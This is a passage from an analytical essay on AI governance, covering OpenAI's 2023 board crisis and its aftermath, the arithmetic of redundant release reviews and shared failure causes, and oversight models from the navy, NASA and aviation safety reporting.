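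Afterwards the directors had other reasons to stay silent. Bloomberg reported that employees who had complained were afraid of what Altman might do if he found out. Murati had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, infers from the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting that the board stayed quiet largely to protect her. The directors also worried that a detailed public accusation of dishonesty could bring a lawsuit. In December they were still declining to explain themselves because an independent investigation was under way. Trial witnesses later blamed bad legal advice for the board's handling of the dismissal, but the experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

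The directors had one chance to cite a specific example safely, because Altman was prepared to confirm it. During the talks about his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's sources. The directors refused because they feared that an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for his dismissal. They believed the real problem was a long pattern, which is much harder to explain in a press release.

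### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review what had happened. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including some with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because of "a breakdown in trust" between them. The board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

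WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not show that the board was wrong to remove him, because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive whom it could also have kept. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, takes the review to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than the published wording supports. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the directors' reasons. That means they sincerely doubted Altman's candour, whether or not they were right.

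According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is consistent with the directors' complaints about safety approvals, because they were concerned about whether Altman had told them the truth about them. In December 2023, Toner had already attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust rather than AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

OpenAI has never published the full findings, as PYMNTS notes. The summary does not list the incidents that destroyed the directors' trust or specify which allegations the lawyers could confirm. Shivon Zilis, a former director and a witness for Musk, testified that this secrecy worried her more than anything else about the affair. OpenAI may have wanted to protect witnesses, since people speak more freely to investigators in private. It could still have published a list of the allegations, marking each as confirmed, refuted or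 unresolved, without naming any witnesses.

The special committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Still, a finding that the dismissal was justified would have cast doubt on the deal that put them on the board, so outsiders had particular reason to want to see the evidence. On the committee's recommendation, the board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board. The board also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff.

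### What the trial added

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 revealed much that the summary had left out, but it did not test the review. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent law firm had investigated independently, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The jury, whose verdict was only advisory, sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

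Much of the new evidence concerns Murati. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening. Murati, whom the board had chosen to lead the company, told Altman what the directors were saying and hoped that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Her signature was the first on the employees' letter.

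Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and seemed not to understand that her own support would have helped greatly to legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ...". The directors had assumed that Murati would defend their decision because she shared their complaints, but they had apparently not secured her agreement before they acted. Murati's own explanation was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

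Sutskever's evidence shows that little was done to check parts of the case. He spent about a year on the case, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he acknowledged in his deposition that he had taken many of the memo's claims from Murati without speaking to the people they concerned. For example, he had not asked the lawyer Jason Kwon about the disputed advice on GPT-4 Turbo. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said the affair had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

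Some of the case was first-hand. Toner had found the discrepancy in the GPT-4 approvals herself, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner. The directors could have vouched for such incidents in public without exposing an employee. Publishing Sutskever's memo would have been riskier, because one false claim in it could have discredited the rest.

### Who could block the decision

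In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board loses real authority because its managers know more than it does. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had made up their own minds by 17 November, but they needed other people to accept the decision, and those people could refuse. Anyone whose cooperation a decision needs, and who can withhold it with little harm to themselves, has a practical veto, though no charter mentions it.

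OpenAI's employees had that power because the company's value lay largely in what they knew. Mass resignation is normally a weak threat, since most people need their salaries and few employers could absorb 700 people at once. Microsoft's offer meant that staff could threaten to leave knowing they would have jobs, colleagues and computers to go to.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, an arrangement OpenAI had designed to keep investors from controlling it. OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft had rights to use its technology. The directors had no duty to consult Microsoft, but they gave it almost no notice of Altman's dismissal, which left Nadella to reassure his own shareholders about a decision he could not explain. He testified that he "never got clarity" on the reasons and called the dismissal "amateur city", according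 to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

A pending share sale added to the pressure. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would fail if the company collapsed, which gave many employees a large financial reason to want the crisis over quickly, and Altman's return was the quickest way to end it.

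Not everyone signed the letter for money. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people thought Altman had done nothing wrong.

People also sign such letters partly because others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each willing to riot once a certain number of others had started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other needed two instead, only the first person would riot, even though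 the rest of the crowd is the same.

OpenAI's letter probably spread in a similar way, since each colleague who threatened to leave gave the others less reason to stay. If so, early signatures from people like Murati mattered far more than the last few hundred. The directors might have slowed the letter by persuading a handful of executives before it began, rather than 770 people.

The directors' only threat was to let the company collapse. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because a charity exists for its purpose and need not preserve its business. But the threat had little force while Microsoft stood ready to hire the staff, who would have continued the same work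 with no nonprofit overseeing them. Sutskever did not want that outcome, and he changed sides. The directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, but practical obstacles prevented it.

### Would an explanation have saved the decision?

One view is that the board lost because it communicated badly. If so, a specific explanation on the Friday would probably have kept Murati in post, calmed Microsoft and divided the staff. Some evidence supports this view. Nadella's first public response was to affirm Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI and to Murati as its new leader. The employees' letter complained about how the board had removed Altman. At one meeting, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves, resign or watch the executives quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

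Murati's conduct is the best evidence against this view. She had supplied many of the complaints, and by early Monday she was texting Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, yet she still wanted him back. But by then the company was in danger, and a person could believe every complaint and still think reinstating Altman was the lesser evil. An explanation on the Friday, before anyone had threatened to leave, might have had a better chance.

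Another view is that the structure could never have worked, whatever explanation the board gave, because a nonprofit board cannot control a business that depends on investors' money and on employees who own shares. The governance experts interviewed in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) disagreed about this. One of them, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, found the nonprofit structure sensible but wondered whether the pressure to make money had been too great. The theory explains why the directors had so little room for error, but it does not easily explain why Nadella first endorsed Altman's replacement. Microsoft probably would not have begun that way if it had been bound to fight any dismissal.

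In their accounts, the directors give more weight to Altman's resistance. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman's texts show him and Nadella rejecting a compromise over the board's membership and preparing a "plan b". An OpenAI lawyer pressed Toner to reverse her decision, arguing that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Yet Altman also told Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", which may have been sincere or part of the bargaining. Fighting one's own dismissal is not misconduct, and the staff and Microsoft were free to take his side.

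If resistance decided the outcome, an explanation would have been quickly rebutted, and advance notice would have given Altman time to organise. Secrecy before the dismissal would then have been reasonable, but silence afterwards would still have been a mistake, because it made his supporters' account the only one available.

A short, checkable statement on the Friday would probably have slowed the revolt, but it would not have secured the dismissal. If the directors had made the discrepancy in the GPT-4 approvals public and promised an outside inquiry, employees would have had a fact to argue about and Nadella would have had a reason to wait. The share sale and many people's loyalty to Altman would have remained. Poor communication best explains why the board lost so quickly and completely, though it might have lost anyway because of the practical vetoes.

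The directors could also have suspended Altman while an outside lawyer checked the evidence. The staff would then only have had to wait for a result. A suspension would also have given Altman several weeks to campaign, which the directors feared most, and they might still have lost. But they would have had a tested case that other people could judge. The departing directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board until the review was over, and D'Angelo kept his seat, partly so that someone on the board would remember what had happened.

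### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Outside advisers usually have no legal power, so they depend even more on others' consent. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Eight outsiders, including academics and a former diplomat, were to meet four times that year and advise on issues such as facial recognition.

One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google wanted a range of political views, but more than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

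Here, too, employees had an effective veto, although they used it against an appointment and the council never gave any advice. Google had presented the membership as settled, so objectors could change it only by public protest. The company might have kept some kind of council if it had first invited comments on a list of candidates, though a council without conservatives would have drawn complaints from other people. Google did not appoint another outside council. It said it would find different ways to get outside opinions, and it kept using the internal review process it had set up in 2018, in which senior executives decided the hardest cases. The protest therefore removed a member whom many employees distrusted but left the decisions with management.

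Outside oversight worked better for a time at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. The company set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and the following year accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition in its cameras. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings.

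The board publicly objected the same day. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine members, a majority of the board, announced their resignations on 6 June. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said that he had wanted to start a public discussion and that the drones were far from use. The departing members said they had lost faith in Axon's willingness to take their advice.

Unlike OpenAI's directors, Axon's advisers had studied the proposal, taken a recorded vote and explained their objections, but Axon was free to ignore them. Their public protest probably contributed to the pause, though its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the wider outcry and Axon's likely knowledge that people were about to resign. An adviser can carry out a threat to resign only once. Later in 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, chose its members and again gave it only the power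 to advise.

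## When adding more checks helps and when it does not

After a failure of oversight, people often call for another reviewer, committee or board. An extra check can make things worse, and how much it helps depends on what happens when reviewers disagree and how often they all make the same mistake.

### Letting danger through and stopping safe work

A reviewer can wrongly approve a dangerous new AI model or wrongly object to a safe one. Suppose three people review every release. Each approves a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time and objects to a safe one 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to err. The outcome then depends heavily on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

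| Rule | A dangerous model goes ahead | A safe model is held up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, one objection is enough | 0.1% | 14% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, all must object | 27% | 0.01% |

If one objection is enough to hold up a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all three reviewers miss the danger (0.1³, or 0.1%). But any of them can also raise a false alarm, so this rule holds up one safe model in seven. If all three must object, a dangerous model gets through when even one reviewer misses the danger (1 − 0.9³, or about 27%), so three reviewers protect the public less well than one. Only requiring two objections makes both kinds of mistake less likely than they are with a single reviewer.

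Whether any one reviewer should be able to stop a release depends on the danger. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed releases are dangerous. Letting one reviewer stop a release, instead of requiring two, would prevent about one more dangerous release for every 250 extra safe ones it held up. That is worthwhile for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, at least if a hold-up means a few weeks' delay, but probably not for a model that might flatter its users.

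### What to do about a split verdict

Economists have studied the same choice in companies that decide which projects to fund. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985 working paper) compares two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one office approves it and then a second does too. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so a single approval is enough. If reviewers apply the same standards in both, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

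The two arrangements differ only in what they do with mixed reviews. Two reviewers like those in the example above would disagree about 9.5 per cent of safe models and 18 per cent of dangerous ones. If 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, they would disagree about 93 safe models and 3.6 dangerous ones on average. Stopping all of these models is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 26 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, where the number of votes needed can also be chosen.

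Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviewers can communicate at no cost, the same projects pass whether every reviewer must approve them or any reviewer can veto them. In practice, the two rules differ when a reviewer has not heard about a project, because the project waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. The power of OpenAI's SSC to halt a release works like a veto, whereas its right of approval should make the company wait. This is another reason the unpublished scope of that right matters.

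Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, included both kinds of mistake in a theory of reliable organisations and used it to study NASA before and after the accident. The distinction helps to explain the night before the launch. In principle, any level of management could stop a shuttle flight by withholding approval. In practice, the engineers' objection needed the support of Thiokol's managers and then of NASA's booster managers, so several people had to agree to stop the launch, as in the bottom row of the table, although nobody had changed the official procedure.

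### Overlap and shared causes

The political scientist Martin Landau began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by describing how an airliner he was on landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau was arguing against reformers who wanted to remove all duplication from government. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a highly reliable system if there are enough spares. In the example above, each extra reviewer who can stop a release cuts the chance of missing a danger by 90%.

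Overlap can also reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of rocket launches. The American defence department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and it became clear how overpriced this was only when a second company, SpaceX, offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, if two evaluators test the same AI model separately and get different answers, they know at least one is wrong.

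Landau's arithmetic works only if the checks fail independently. Reliability engineers developed a simple way to account for shared failures, the beta-factor model, for nuclear plants in the 1970s. The beta factor is the proportion of each check's failures that come from a cause affecting all the checks at once. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangers, and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause. The shared cause then makes both checks miss the same 2 per cent of dangers. Each check also misses 8 per cent independently, so both miss another 0.64 per cent by coincidence (0.08²). In total, about 2.6 per cent of dangers get past both checks, compared with 1 per cent if all their failures were independent.

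| Number of checks, any of which can stop a release | All miss a danger, if independent | All miss a danger, if a fifth of misses are shared | A safe model is held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 19% |

In the table's third column, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 2 per cent however many checks a company adds, while false alarms keep increasing, though more slowly if the checks also share causes of false alarm. Making the existing checks more independent works better. If only a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, two checks would miss 1.8 per cent of dangers, with no extra false alarms.

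The cold on the morning of Challenger's launch stiffened both rubber rings in the booster joint, so the backup seal failed along with the first.

In AI oversight, the most obvious shared cause of failure is information. OpenAI's SAG, its managers and the SSC may all rely on the same test results and briefing. If the test failed to measure a dangerous ability, each of them could review the model carefully and still approve it. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, one bad test makes a hole in every slice. Overseers may also share members or a financial interest, as OpenAI's two boards do.

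### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Nearly all the directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap has an advantage, because directors on both boards hear what the company's board hears. OpenAI's nonprofit directors complained in 2022 and 2023 that they learned of things too late.

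The Foundation's board is a weak second check, though, because most of its members would be reviewing decisions they had already taken part in. Nobody knows what proportion of their mistakes the two boards would share. If they shared four fifths, adding the second board would reduce the chance of missing a danger only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had asked for a little more separation through a second director who, like Zico Kolter, would serve only the Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the one-year deadline. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which gives the company little credit, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

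The Delaware Department of Justice had asked for at least two Foundation directors who were not also company directors. OpenAI now has two, but it met the request without taking anyone off the company's board. Its agreement with the California Attorney General refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, and in July it had added two other people to both boards. Over the year, the number of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board rose from seven out of eight to nine out of eleven. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano, the two who sit only on that board, would need the votes of four of the other nine to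 overrule the company.

The two have more influence on the SSC, although any other director on the committee also sits on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and can interpret test results himself. He is also probably more worried than most directors. He puts the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three, and does not think the industry is on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He may well question evidence that satisfies everyone else.

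But much of Christiano's information will come from OpenAI, as everyone else's does. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests advanced models. That post could have given him a separate source of evidence about OpenAI, but he will take no part there in matters concerning the company or in any model evaluations. This sensibly avoids a conflict of interest, but it also makes him rely more on what OpenAI tells him.

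Directors who serve only the Foundation still share the financial interest. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and it will receive many more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The charter's ban on weighing stockholders' interests in safety decisions is hard to apply here, because the Foundation is a stockholder and spends its money on charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that protecting the value of the Foundation's shares serves the mission.

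Under the agreement with California, directors who sit on both boards receive annual training meant to keep their loyalties clear. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors how to put the mission before the company's interests.

### When checkers rely on each other

People may also do a job differently when they know that someone else is doing it too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure.

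Part of his argument is that adding safeguards makes a system more complex, which can create new ways for it to fail. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. In AI oversight, each new evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another person a thief could steal it from.

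Sagan also expected guards to take less care if they thought their colleagues would deal with any trouble, and managers to take more risks if they felt well protected. An AI company could have both problems. Its specialists might hurry a review because a committee of directors will look at the model later, while the directors assume the specialists have been thorough. Managers might also propose a riskier test because two groups have to examine it.

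Reviewers in a hierarchy can reasonably set a somewhat lower standard than they would alone, as they do in Sah and Stiglitz's model, because a bad project also has to get past someone else. This is dangerous when the second reviewer is less careful than the first expects.

The harm this does depends on how quickly people's effort falls. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, replaces this with a proportional fall of 15 or 5 per cent. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

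| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard is already slightly harmful and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn considers this implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and the people running them evidently think it works. He adds that numbers can make people more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to lose may stand and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that one traitor cannot act alone. A safety reviewer might likewise find it easier to object to a launch with a colleague's support.

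Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltration by attackers made extra guards counterproductive, and reduced effort by the guards made that worse. Managers' greater willingness to take risks did not by itself make adding guards backfire. The simulation assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew, so it is better evidence against adding guards without adding supervision than against adding guards at all.

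Landau's case for overlap is strongest when checkers gather their own evidence and each must reach a verdict before hearing the others'. An outside evaluator who runs separate tests on a model comes close to meeting these conditions. Sagan's warning applies more to people who share a duty, read the same summary and can each assume that someone else checked the details. A second board with almost the same members as the first adds little of the benefit Landau saw in overlap, and it may still give managers and the public the false confidence that Sagan feared.

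Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already staged, which could show how well guard forces of different sizes performed. An AI company could similarly plant a known flaw in a practice safety report and give the report to two reviewers separately. Over enough trials, the number of flaws that both missed would give a rough estimate of how often they make the same mistakes. Reviewers who know it is an exercise will probably take more care than usual, as Bunn acknowledges guards do, so the estimate could make them look more reliable than they are.

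## Safeguards with a record in other industries

For most safeguards, researchers have to look at what happened after real organisations adopted them. A nuclear plant can test its guards with mock attacks, but nobody can stage a realistic financial crisis or sink a submarine to test a safeguard. Organisations tend to adopt safeguards just after a disaster, when people are being careful anyway, and they usually change several other things at the same time, so accidents may become rarer for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Comparing organisations that adopted a safeguard with similar ones that didn't is more convincing, but disasters are often too rare for that.

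### Engineers who can refuse

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the navy thought had happened. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the pipes of the system meant to bring the submarine to the surface. The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the type thought to have failed. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

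Two months later the navy created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to whether a submarine can keep water out and get back to the surface if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification before its sea trials, and the navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted service. Each certification is a hold point, where work stops until a named reviewer releases it. The reviewers rely on records made when the work was done, such as a form signed by the person responsible for a weld. Without such records they cannot certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

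The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A representative of the technical authority (the engineers who set the standards) and a separate safety office must both agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Managers cannot excuse their own project from a requirement, because the technical authority has to approve every exception.

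Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the navy lost no certified submarine in that period. According to Sullivan, however, the evidence indicates that the Scorpion sank from a cause the programme would not have prevented.

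The old rate includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and losses had slowed well before SUBSAFE. At that rate, the navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. From 1946 to 1963, however, it lost only three: the Cochino after battery explosions, the Stickleback after a collision, and the Thresher. One loss in 40 years is still better than three in 18, but with so few losses, a split at least that favourable to SUBSAFE would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, even if the yearly risk had never changed. Submarines, navigation and training also improved over the same period.

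One case offers some more direct evidence that the programme's aims make a difference. SUBSAFE exists so that submarines can survive serious damage. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and wrecked the bow, but the pressure hull held, and the submarine surfaced and returned to Guam.

The programme also had problems of its own in the mid-1980s. After audits found discrepancies, a senior group reviewed it and found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements. The programme was meant to prevent this kind of normalization of deviance, and its audits led the navy to discover the problem before it lost a submarine. Sullivan was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, so he was not a neutral judge, but he volunteered this episode.

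### NASA's attempts to copy the navy

After the shuttle Columbia was lost, investigators looked for organisations that handled similar dangers well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA with SUBSAFE, the navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation reported a launch failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches.

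This comparison is weaker than it looks. The launch figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups may have used quite different rockets. The board also chose three organisations because they had succeeded, and did not look for organisations that had independent engineers and failed anyway. Perrow criticised accident investigations in general for the same mistake.

Its diagnosis of NASA is better supported. The shuttle programme controlled the budget, the schedule and the safety requirements, so it could waive its own requirements. It had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

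The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power mattered because managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance issue. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

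After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the Rogers Commission called for NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority, and much of the money for safety staff still came from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and the board that investigated the Columbia disaster found the same problem in 2003.

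This time NASA went further, giving formal warrants to named experts, paying them from a central fund, and letting them approve or refuse exceptions to technical standards. But Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced this system with one that used the existing engineering departments. Their chief engineers and the programme managers still had separate chains of command, which met at the administrator's office. In ASK Magazine's *From the Administrator*, Griffin argued that without this separation, either the pressure to finish on time or the engineers' perfectionism would always dominate. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a similar arrangement, in which programmes do not fund the people with technical authority and unresolved disputes can go up to the administrator.

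The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the tank. Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely the next month. The board's proposal would probably have let the two officials stop the launch. They didn't have that power, but they did make the head of the agency take responsibility for the decision, which Challenger's engineers had been unable to do.

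The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without another loss. This is very weak evidence that the reform made flights safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe missions in a row was already about two in three.

Technical authority has since come under strain again. In February 2026 NASA reported that its safety advisory panel had listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel was partly worried about contracts under which NASA buys spaceflight as a service, because they blur responsibility for safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. An engineer's right to refuse is a weaker safeguard when the people who understand the machine work for another organization. Boeing's Starliner capsule flew under such an arrangement in 2024, and its faults left two astronauts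 on the space station for months. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

### Reporting without blame

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

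Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could fine them or suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, therefore sends reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the system, the FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it as a neutral third party.

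A pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. To qualify, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the pilot must send the report within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years, and the violation must not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

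Two analysts read each report within five working days. The reporter's name is on the form, so they can phone with questions, which would be impossible in a completely anonymous system. NASA then returns the part of the form with the name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. When analysts find a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it, because NASA has no power to do so itself. For example, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted cross that marks a closed area.

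By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 aviation safety reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. In June 2025, Wiles wrote in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, and mentioned fears of cuts to the reporting system.

These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it prevents. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Reporting is voluntary, so an airline with more reports may have more honest crews. The article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against the common practice of treating the database as a statistically valid sample. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, warning systems and training have also improved, so the gain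 can't all be credited to the reporting system.

There is better evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. The Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection does not explain the whole increase. Still, an organisation that receives few reports may have many problems it doesn't hear about.

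Information helps only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found, in existing data, more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. Nobody had used that data to separate the routes properly.

### Investigators who do not work for the regulator

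The investigators in that case came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other forms of transport. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, then made it a separate agency in 1974. The department includes the FAA, so investigators who worked for the department might have to blame their own employer.

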